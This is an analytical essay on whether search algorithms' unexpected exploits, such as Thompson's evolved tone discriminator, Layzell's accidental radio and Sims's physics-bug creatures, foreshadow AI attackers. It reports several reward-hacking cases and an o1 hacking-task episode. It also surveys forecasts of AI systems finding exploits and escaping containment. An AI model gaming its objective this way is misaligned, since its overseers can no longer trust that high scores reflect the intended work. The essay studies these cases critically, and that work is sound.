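# Optimizers that found unanticipated exploits, and what they show about non-human attackers

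## The claim that machine search finds flaws people do not imagine

A search, or optimizer, produces candidate solutions, scores them and uses the scores to produce better ones. Engineers use searches to design circuits, train game-playing programs and look for faults in software. Since the 1990s, searches have occasionally returned results their makers had not expected, such as a circuit that relied on stray electrical effects inside its chip, or a way to score many points in the arcade game Q*bert through a bug that the researchers could not explain. Several writers on computer security and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat these results as a preview of how a non-human attacker would behave.

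In its strongest form, the claim is that a machine search should routinely find failures that no person has imagined. Human attackers learn from other humans and start from techniques that have worked before. They also share many of the designer's assumptions about how anyone would use the system, because they grew up with the same machines and read the same manuals. A search has no such background. It keeps whatever raises its score, and a route that an engineer would dismiss as absurd is no harder to try than a sensible one. Nothing in the procedure steers it back toward the familiar. If the claim is right, a defender who has prepared for every known attack is still unprepared for many that a search would find.

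The importance of the claim depends largely on what "routinely" means. An attacker that finds a flaw nobody imagined once a decade is a much smaller problem than one that does so every day.

### How a search works

A program that plans a delivery van's route might start with the stops in any order, swap two of them, and keep the swap if the new order saves miles. Miles saved is the objective, the score that the search is designed to raise. The program compares routes only by their mileage on the map, so if the map wrongly shows a bridge over a river, the winning route may well cross it.

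An evolutionary algorithm runs the same loop on a population. To design a paper plane, it might begin with fifty random folding patterns, have someone fly them all, and keep the ten that went farthest. It would then make the next fifty by copying those ten with small random changes and by mixing folds from different patterns. Researchers in this field call the objective "fitness".

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Security technologist Bruce Schneier retells a well-known example in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). In 2015 a program was given the controls of the 1970s game Breakout and rewarded for scoring points, but it was not given the rules. It learned to dig a tunnel through one column of bricks so that the ball bounced off the back wall.

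An exploit raises a score or breaks a system in a way its designers did not intend. Schneier describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its author wanted.

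A failure class is a kind of flaw defined by a shared mechanism. One example is writing past the end of a memory buffer, as when a program sets aside room for 100 characters, receives 150, and overwrites whatever sits next in memory. Many programs have had this kind of flaw, and each such flaw is an instance of the class.

### Three levels of novelty

People who retell these finds usually call them unanticipated, and the word covers very different achievements.

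At level 1, the experimenters did not foresee the flaw. One example is the backwards vacuum cleaner, where anyone who had turned the machine around could have seen the problem. At level 2, nobody knew of the flaw. A new buffer overflow in a web browser is at this level, even though programmers have guarded against buffer overflows for decades. At level 3, nobody had described the class of failure. People have found flaws at this level too. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to calculate with a secret key can reveal the key, and other researchers later found the same weakness in many products.

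A level 1 surprise depends at least as much on the experimenter as on the search. Suppose a simulator has twenty exploitable bugs and its author could list five of them. A search that finds one of the twenty at random will surprise the author three times out of four. But a colleague told to spend a week trying to break the simulator might have listed all twenty. The author's surprise is sincere, but it is poor evidence about what people can imagine.

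Level 2 finds are stronger evidence, since they show that a search can reach flaws people had missed. But the machine may have found them only because it can try a million inputs where a person tries fifty. Only a level 3 find bears directly on the idea that a non-human attacker would find kinds of failure no human has thought of. The difference also matters to defenders. A programming language that checks every write against the length of its buffer stops overflows, including those nobody has found yet, but doesn't protect against a mechanism nobody has described.

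Whether a flaw counts as new depends on how broadly the classes of known flaws are defined. Every flaw fits a class as broad as "the program trusted something it should not have", and any flaw can be called new if the classes are narrow enough. A reasonable test is to count a flaw as an instance of a known class if the existing defences against that class would have stopped it.

### Who has made the argument

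Schneier states the claim most directly. His report for the Belfer Center predicts that AI systems will find exploits in tax codes, financial rules and political processes as well as in software. He writes of these future hackers, "They'll think like aliens." He gives two main reasons. AI systems consider more solutions, and more types of solution, than people do because they have nothing like the human limit on how many things one can hold in mind at once. They also lack the context and norms that would lead a person to see a trick as cheating. He makes the same case in *When AIs Start Hacking*, a shorter essay published the same month on his blog, Schneier on Security.

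The problem is that the meaning of "unanticipated" shifts over the course of Schneier's report. One of the report's two definitions of a hack is something a system allows that is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers". Human hacks meet this definition too. Schneier's example is the first hockey player to curve the blade of a stick, which the rules did not cover because no one had thought of it. By the end of the report, Schneier predicts that AI systems will hack "in ways we can't anticipate", where "we" seems to include everybody. The examples in between do not support this broader claim. A simulated soccer player learned to kick the ball out of bounds, so that the goalkeeper had to leave the goal open to throw it back in. A program that was supposed to stack blocks flipped one over instead, because the objective measured the height of the block's bottom face. The designers did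 not anticipate these exploits, but a person might have found either one.

Schneier makes bolder predictions in the same report. He expects a difference in kind as well as in degree, and thinks some hacks of the financial system will probably be "simply beyond human comprehension". He repeated the first claim at a security conference in 2022, according to *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, on his book *A Hacker's Mind*, describes machines exploiting social systems "in unimaginable ways".

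Schneier has one stronger example, the 37th move of the second game the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He calls it a move that no human would have chosen. People had studied Go for many centuries, so a surprising move there is more significant than a surprising result in a newly written simulator. But finding a strong move in a game is different from finding a flaw in a system.

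In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, responded to the hope that AI would be safe as a mere tool, software that looks for solutions and has no aims of its own. He argued that a powerful search can satisfy its formal criterion in a way nobody wanted, and he cited evolved circuits as small examples that already existed. One circuit told two frequencies apart without the clock that engineers normally consider necessary. Another was supposed to produce an oscillating signal and did so by picking up radio waves from a nearby computer, an experiment that *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes. Bostrom wrote that human design thinking is "poorly equipped to exploit or even account for in retrospect" such methods.

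By Bostrom's own account, the researchers could explain the radio in retrospect. He also conceded that the searches of his day were harmless because they were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world. More computing power alone would not fix this, he argued, because the number of possible plans grows too fast. He thought a dangerous machine would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as a normal adult's. On this view, the circuits show that searches take odd routes, but how far those routes can lead depends on abilities the circuits did not have.

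Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, stated the idea most carefully in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and upset the pieces.

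Uncontainability can come from superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could play at least as well as Deep Blue. It can also come from searching a part of the space that people handle badly, which a program can do even if it is less capable than a person overall. Yudkowsky, one of the writers most worried about superhuman AI, writes in his entry for the reference site Arbital that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this second description, so he does not read them as signs of superhuman ability.

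He reserves the term "strong uncontainability" for an agent that wins by using facts the observer lacks. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner, for example, would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. This is a stricter standard than level 3. Kocher's timing attack was a new class of failure, but it would not meet this standard because other cryptographers understood it as soon as they read about it.

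### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Schneier has returned to the subject several times, and his emphasis has changed. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) reported that AI agents could now carry out whole attacks on their own. They cited, among other evidence, the company XBOW, whose system reached the top of a US leaderboard for reporting software flaws after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. They argued that an AI agent need only excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker. None of this requires a new kind of flaw. The essay ends by mentioning paths "we can't imagine yet", but they have already labelled their forecasts as speculation by that point, and they mean defence as well as attack.

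Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Schneier expects such models to be equally good at finding undiscovered tax loopholes, which is a level 2 prediction. He writes that "we have no idea" whether they could find loopholes more complex than the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which moves profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. His main worry two months later, in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), was that AI gives the ability to attack to people who have neither the skill nor the professional norms that usually come from long training. Such people can do enormous damage with techniques that are thirty years old.

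Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* recounts one of their examples, in which OpenAI's model o1 was asked to break into computer systems to retrieve files and found that one of the servers was not running because of a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to illustrate persistence. As evidence of novelty it would rank at level 1, since the people who set the test had not planned the obstacle. Their case for an AI victory rests mainly on what a far more capable machine might do, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* discusses technologies that an advanced AI might develop. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theory, illustrated with parables and analogies, where readers would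 expect evidence. Their complaint gives some reason to examine the record of machine search closely, since it provides at least some evidence.

### What a search needs before it can find anything

Schneier acknowledges the main limit in the Belfer Center report. Before an AI system can begin to optimize, someone must express the rules of the environment in a form the computer can use, set a goal, and supply feedback on progress. Go meets these conditions easily. Most known cases of reward hacking come from simulations because they meet the conditions too. To invent the curved hockey stick, a machine would have to model the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck, which Schneier called science fiction in 2021. He expected AI to exploit financial systems first, because their rules are already nearly algorithms, and he thought ambiguity would help protect other systems in the near term.

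The condition that the rules be formalized is slightly too strong. The evolved radio ran on physical transistors and the vacuum cleaner drove around an actual floor, so nobody had to formalize the physics. Language models have also weakened the condition, since they can read a tax code as ordinary text.

Feedback is harder to do without. In his May 2026 essay, Schneier expects the models to propose many tax tricks that do not work, and leaves the sorting to lawyers and accountants. Software is a much better target because running an attack shows whether it works.

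In security work, a search gets its feedback from an oracle, a test that detects faults. A common oracle checks for crashes. But a program that quietly sends one customer's records to another does not crash, so a search that checks only for crashes will miss that leak however many inputs it tries. People generally write these tests, and they write them for harms they can already describe. This weakens the strongest version of the claim, because the search can try any method but people have already defined which outcomes count. A search could still find a new mechanism that leads to a familiar harm, which would be a level 3 find.

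### Whether reasoning from security carries over

In 2023 Quintin Pope, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), published a long reply to Yudkowsky that questioned applying intuitions from computer security to machine learning. Pope argued that a security defence that blocks 99% of novel attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that works 99% of the time does not decay in this way, since the training process does not search for weaknesses in the method. Machine learning also tolerates changes of a kind that would ruin a cryptographic system. For example, engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some models and lose little performance.

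A commenter answered that training is itself a search for a program that scores well, so anyone who picks an objective has to ask what else would satisfy it. The resulting program may also reason about the safeguards around it, even if the training process never does. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an adversary, but denied that this makes training adversarial.

Pope's distinction weakens the anecdotes as evidence about attackers. Nobody was trying to stop the soccer program. Researchers seldom write simulators to withstand attack, so a loophole in one is weak evidence about a browser that specialists have been hardening for twenty years. Security reasoning plainly applies to a criminal who runs a search against that browser, because the criminal has chosen the objective on purpose and will change it when the defence changes. The most relevant evidence should therefore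 come from searches run against defended targets.

### Four questions for each case

It helps to ask what the search was scored on when telling a strong case from a weak one. An exploit is unremarkable if the objective had an obvious gap. The objective also determines which faults the search could detect.

How new was the flaw, on the three levels above? The experimenters' astonishment settles only the lowest of them.

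It is hard to tell how often such finds occur, because researchers write up the runs that did something strange and leave out the many ordinary ones. A single exploit is little evidence of what an attacker could do routinely until someone reports how many attempts it took.

In 2016 a system called Mayhem won a contest in which programs attacked and patched one another's software without human help. It then competed against human teams in a tournament at the same convention and came last.

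## A circuit that used electrical effects outside its design

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved one of the two circuits that Bostrom cited and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone (1,000 cycles a second) from a 10 kHz tone. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

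Thompson gave an evolutionary algorithm 100 logic cells, from which it had to build a circuit that could distinguish a wave that repeats every millisecond from one that repeats ten times as often. Each cell responds to a change at its input within about five nanoseconds, and a millisecond is 200,000 times as long. A clock would make the task easy, because the circuit could count ticks until the wave repeats. A resistor and a capacitor would also work, since together they charge at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither option. According to him, many people thought the task impossible.

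### How the search worked

The cells sat in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by loading a new file of settings. Thompson had a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell connects to its four neighbours. It can combine their signals by a simple logical rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1", or pass a signal straight through. Eighteen bits set each cell's rule and connections, so 1,800 bits describe the whole circuit. No combination of bits could damage the chip, so the algorithm could safely try any string.

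The algorithm started from 50 random strings. A desktop PC loaded each one onto the chip, and a tone generator fed the circuit ten half-second bursts, five of each frequency, in random order. During each burst an integrator, a device that adds up voltage over time, recorded the circuit's total output. Thompson defined the fitness as

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁Σ₁ − k₂Σ₁₀ |

Here Σ₁ is the sum of the five integrator readings for the 1 kHz bursts, and Σ₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kHz bursts. The constants are k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. A circuit scored well if its average output voltage during one tone was very different from its average during the other. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference, the output could go high for either tone.

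The odd-looking constants close a loophole in the experiment's objective. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with both constants set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output received a small score, even though it was useless for the task. The search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this by adjusting the constants until a straight copy scored zero.

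To make each new generation, the algorithm kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others. Higher-ranked strings were more likely to become parents, and the top one had, on average, twice as many offspring as the one in the middle. The algorithm mixed two parents 70% of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts for both tones and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800, the high and low outputs had swapped tones, which did not affect the score because the formula used an absolute value. The last occasional errors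 disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson saw no further change when he ran the search to generation 5,000.

### A quarter of a million circuits out of 2¹⁸⁰⁰

Testing fifty circuits a generation for 5,000 generations takes 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, that is about fourteen and a half days of testing. Thompson reported that the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which he was busy with another project.

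A string of 1,800 bits has 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹. The search tried roughly one in 3 × 10⁵³⁶ of them. If every atom in the observable universe had been a chip testing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ strings in total.

Thompson's search tested only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so its success can't be explained by a machine's ability to try everything. The fraction makes success look less likely than it was, because a great many strings produce circuits that behave alike, and any working circuit would have been enough. But the search still had to reach one from a population in which no circuit could do the task at all.

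The search succeeded because its objective gave credit for small improvements. Thompson's earlier experiments, which failed, had scored circuits only on whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0. Under that rule, a circuit slightly better than its parents scored no higher, so the search could not select for it. Thompson fixed this by scoring circuits on the voltage itself.

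### What design conventions are for

The search did have one large advantage over an engineer, which was that it did not have to follow the conventions of digital design.

A digital designer treats every cell as something that outputs either 0 or 1. Physically, a cell is a small group of transistors whose voltage can, at least briefly, take any value in between. Designers can ignore this because they follow certain rules. The most important one restricts feedback, where a cell's output travels round the circuit and affects its own input. It allows feedback only at controlled moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every cell has time to settle at 0 or 1 before its inputs change again.

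Thompson argues that people need these rules to cope with designing circuits. Without them, someone designing his circuit on paper would need equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it, and would have to consider them all together at every stage. People therefore break a system into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect one another, and build up from there. The evolutionary algorithm needed no equations because it loaded each circuit onto a real chip and measured the output, so it could test circuits full of uncontrolled feedback as easily as circuits that followed the rules.

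Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed. He added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

This is the experiment's best support for the claim about non-human attackers, since some of the habits that keep engineers away from strange designs exist only because people have to understand what they build.

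### What the circuit relied on

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1), and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and picked another. Some cells had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, so Thompson checked those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

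Some of the thirty-two remaining cells had no connected path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their immediate neighbours, perhaps through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one conductor induces a voltage in another.

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published a much deeper analysis of the circuit. Its input was a square wave, which jumps between high and low. At 1 kHz the wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time, and at 10 kHz for 50. Thompson and Layzell found that within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit's feedback loops stopped and almost everything in it sat still. When the input dropped, the loops restarted, and within 200 nanoseconds the output settled at the right value for the length of the pulse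 that had just ended. The circuit had somehow kept track of time while no part of it was switching.

They checked this carefully. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse, and a detector they built to catch very brief signals found none going round the loops. A simulation of the circuit could not distinguish the tones, and neither could a copy they assembled from separate chips, so the effect depended on some physical property of the original. They guessed that charge was slowly building up or draining in parasitic capacitance, which is capacitance that no designer put there on purpose. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* repeated that explanation three years later, still qualified with "possibly".

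Thompson and Layzell explained most of the rest. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate differently depending on what the pulse has left behind, and two other parts turn that brief difference into a steady output. The delays on the connections between these parts are critical. The unconnected cells all lay on or next to those connections, and when the researchers varied the delays in simulation, the result was similar to disturbing the cells. They also established that the circuit returns to a fixed state every time the input goes high, which makes it unlikely to drift into failure after long use. They could not identify the small physical effect that did the timing.

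### Where popular accounts go wrong

The experiment is often retold, with some details exaggerated. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, which sowbug (2012) quotes on a personal blog, describes a chip that used 37 logic gates, five of them disconnected from the rest. It says that disabling any one of the five left the chip unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells and reports that clamping the unconnected cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a slight delay before the output changed. Only clamping the one at the bottom right caused severe problems.

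Scholars have exaggerated too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation, says that the circuit worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". In fact it worked perfectly across the 10-degree range, centred on about 31°C, that the chip had gone through during the search. Thompson tested it outside that range by warming the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At both extremes, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. This did not surprise Thompson, because the circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. The collection also treats electromagnetic coupling as an established fact, although Thompson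 had offered it as one of two possibilities.

Thompson tested how closely the circuit depended on its particular patch of silicon by loading the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best string lost about 7% of its fitness, but another was within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the best string again got worse, but another worked perfectly. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit's performance also fell on other chips of the same type, as popular accounts suggest. But the circuit depended only partly on the silicon where it evolved, and a little more search could repair the loss, at least on the same chip.

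### The evolved radio

The second circuit that Bostrom cited came from Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Layzell had by then stopped using FPGAs. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998), he complained that they gave a researcher no control over the type of basic component and were hard to analyse, because test equipment could reach only a small part of the chip. He built his own board, a matrix of electronic switches that a computer could set to connect plug-in components in any combination.

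For the oscillator, Layzell plugged in ten transistors and set a target of 25 kHz. He provided no capacitors, which usually set an oscillator's frequency. Ten transistors wired together at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate, and when he rewarded only oscillation, the search never got started. So he also rewarded strong output, even if it was just noise. A circuit with a frequency above 60 Hz earned an additional score for keeping that frequency steady and close to the target.

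Of 20 runs, ten produced proper oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. In other runs, some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Jon Bird and Layzell worked out that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, using copper tracks on the board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to look like an oscillator's output. The circuits' inputs were so sensitive that the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

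Other circuits also depended on equipment around them. One batch worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was flowing to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the mains supply was extensively filtered.

In New Scientist, Graham-Rowe's *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002) called the radio an "accidental reinvention". That is fair, since engineers had been building receivers for about a century, though the search arrived at one by an unusual route. Jason Lohn, who worked on evolved designs at NASA, similarly told Salon in *When machines breed* (2004) that a number of algorithms had come up with designs that other inventors had already patented.

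Bird and Layzell pointed out that an earlier device had also developed its own sensor. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron solution in which metal threads grew between electrodes. He rewarded the device with more current when it responded as he wanted, and in about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

### How much the circuits support the claim

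In both experiments, the search used physical effects that the designers' model left out. A digital designer's model contains no stray charge, and Layzell's plan for an oscillator did not include his colleagues' computers. Neither search needed a description of these effects, because they were physically present and changed the score. Outside electronics, simulated creatures have similarly exploited errors in physics programs.

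Neither circuit broke into or disabled anything, so both are far from being attackers. Thompson's did exactly what he had asked for, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls it "a hoped-for result". In *Creatures from primordial silicone*, another New Scientist article, he said he wanted to see what would happen "if you let evolution break out of the constraints that humans have". He did not foresee the timing mechanism, but he expected the search to use the chip's physics in ways that designers avoid.

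The radio is closer to an exploit, and it is a clear case of reward hacking. The weakness in the objective was fairly easy to see, though. Layzell rewarded noise because nothing else would get the search going. He also expected interference from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz and creates a hum in wiring at that frequency. He set the 60 Hz floor to stop circuits from earning credit by amplifying the hum, but he missed the source of interference that the radio used.

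Both cases are hard to place at level 3. Engineers knew about coupling, parasitic capacitance and radio interference long before 1996, and they filter power supplies and shield sensitive equipment with metal because of them. People had also used such effects for attacks. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from the screen's radio emissions. An existing defence, a metal enclosure, would probably have stopped the evolved radio from working. Thompson's circuit is harder to classify because it was not a failure. If its timing effect did come from parasitic capacitance, it was a new instance of something chip designers already knew about.

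Knowing about stray effects in general does not seem to have helped anyone predict this one, and Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain it even with the circuit in front of them. I think this is the most impressive thing about the case, and it gives the stronger claim some support. But the hardware caused some of the difficulty. To look at a signal inside the chip, they had to route it to an external pin, and doing so sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or destroyed it. Their incomplete explanation therefore does not show that the mechanism was beyond human understanding.

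Whether attackers could do the same also depends on the conditions of the search. Thompson's algorithm made 250,000 attempts on a chip that it could reset at any time, and every attempt returned a finely graded score. Someone attacking a bank's server usually learns only that the attempt failed, which is even less informative than the pass-or-fail scoring that caused Thompson's earlier experiments to fail. An attacker who owns a copy of the target can build a more informative score.

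### Why the work stopped, and how it resumed

Experiments like Thompson's became very difficult soon afterwards because Xilinx discontinued the chip. The company had published the meaning of every bit in the XC6200 series' configuration files, so a researcher could let an algorithm change any of them. For later chips, manufacturers kept the format secret and often encrypted the files, partly for security. By 2012 the journalist Peter Clarke, who remembered his excitement at reading about Thompson's work, was asking in the title of an EE Times article *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*

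Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the loss of the chip. Other researchers had put more weight on slow testing and the difficulty of evolving anything larger. Both explanations are plausible. Without an open chip, nobody could repeat the experiment in its original form, and companies had little reason to provide one for a method that took two weeks to evolve a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The wider field continued with other hardware and more abstract methods, and some researchers stopped using chips. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator, loosely based on Thompson's, that used the physics of a material to separate 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although not every attempt to evolve one succeeded.

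The revival began when Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser worked out the file format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it at a hackers' conference in Hamburg in 2015. Whitley and colleagues used the iCE40 to evolve a simple oscillator of a kind Thompson had made before the tone discriminator. Their oscillator hit the target frequency during the test, but its frequency drifted by as much as 100 Hz when they measured it for longer.

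A year later, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan reported in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) that they had successfully repeated the tone experiment itself on an iCE40. Their setup could load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier approaches. Their *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022) reports that shrinking the configuration files saves more than 11 hours on an experiment with 250,000 circuits. Whitley continued the work in a doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024).

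The new experiments confirm that this kind of result can be very specific to one chip. Whitley and colleagues loaded their best evolved oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. An attacker who found an exploit like this on their own chip would have the same problem with the victim's chip. As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. An attacker could do that too, but it would rule out any exploit that depended on the peculiarities of a single chip.

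## Simulated creatures that exploited errors in physics programs

Thompson and Layzell ran their searches on real hardware. Most searches for robots and mechanisms run in simulators because they are faster and nothing breaks. A simulated world has no stray charge or radio waves, but a search can exploit errors in its physics program, much as Thompson's search exploited the physical properties of the silicon.

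The best-known examples come from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s while working for the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Each creature was made of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. Sims's evolutionary algorithm varied the body and the network together. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth of each generation survived to reproduce. After 50 to 100 generations, Sims had paddling swimmers, water snakes and walkers that crept like inchworms. The process also produced creatures that moved in ways no real object could.

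### How a simulator moves an object

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and advances time in small steps. At each step it calculates the forces on an object, divides by the object's mass to get the acceleration, and updates the velocity and position. It then checks for overlapping objects and pushes them apart.

Each of these stages can introduce errors. The simplest programs treat a force as constant for a whole step, although a real force changes continuously. If a program checks for collisions only at the end of a step, an object may already be well inside a wall. Computers store most numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a very large force may not fit. The formula for a force may be accurate only in the situations its author had in mind.

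The crudest way to take a step is the Euler method. It multiplies the current velocity by the length of the step to get the change in position, and the current acceleration by the length of the step to get the change in velocity. To see what goes wrong, suppose someone pulls a 1 kg weight 1 metre out on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and lets go. The stretched spring holds 50 joules of energy. On a real spring without friction, that total stays constant, and the weight never moves faster than 10 metres per second. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the Euler method gives these values:

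| Time (s) | Stretch (m) | Speed (m/s) | Total energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 62.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 10.00 | 78.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 13.75 | 97.7 |

In the first step, the program uses the spring's full force to speed the weight up, but calculates the weight's movement from its starting speed, which is zero. The weight therefore gains kinetic energy without the spring losing any stored energy. By the third step, the weight is moving faster than the real one ever could.

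The energy grows by 25% at every step. For a stretch x, velocity v, mass m, stiffness k and step length h, the energy after one step is

½k(x + hv)² + ½m(v − hkx/m)² = (1 + h²k/m) × (½kx² + ½mv²)

The terms containing x times v cancel, so each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²k/m. Here that factor is 1 + 0.05² × 100, or 1.25. After one simulated second, the spring has 87 times its original energy. After ten seconds, about as long as Sims tested each creature, it has 2.4 × 10¹⁹ times as much. A spring with a hundredth of the stiffness swings a tenth as fast, and its energy grows by only 65% in the same ten seconds. Halving the time step reduces that gain to 28% but doubles the computing required.

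### Swimmers that twitched and jumpers that hit themselves

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which worked well enough for ordinary movement. Then some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The method's errors added up to free energy, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The false energy in the spring grows much faster when the motion is fast, which is why twitching was so effective. This also suggests how a search could find the exploit without any information about integration errors. A slightly quicker twitch gave slightly more energy and a slightly better score, so the algorithm could develop fast twitching through small improvements.

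The version Sims published in 1994 used a better method, which samples the forces several times within each step and shortens the step when the estimated error is too large. For the stiff spring above, a standard method of this kind loses about 0.02% of the energy per step, while Euler's method with the same step size adds 25%.

The jumpers exploited a different mistake, in the code that detects and responds to collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the program threw it into the air. Corners are difficult for this kind of code because it has to push overlapping blocks apart, and at a corner there may be several equally plausible directions. According to a later account, other creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, exploiting a bug in how the program handled momentum.

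Sims fixed these problems. He warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily a practical one.

Taylor and Massey confirmed his warning in 1999 and early 2000, when they rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs using a commercial physics engine, a ready-made simulator sold to game developers. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that they tried to limit the forces at the joints, but some creatures still moved too violently for the engine's 0.05-second time steps. Numerical errors built up until the creature "exploded" and its body parts flew off in random directions. They had to count the engine's warnings during each test and stop any creature that triggered too many. Other engines they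 tried also had weaknesses, and they thought an evolutionary algorithm would "almost inevitably" run into them.

### Soft robots that made their own simulation less accurate

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells of material, some of which expanded and contracted like muscle. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by a rule of thumb. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which were more likely to become unstable, and longer steps for robots with few cells.

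*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes simulated robots that exploited an error in how a physics program handled collisions. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the program simulate them in long time steps. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed them out with an upward force, and the energy from these pushes let the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

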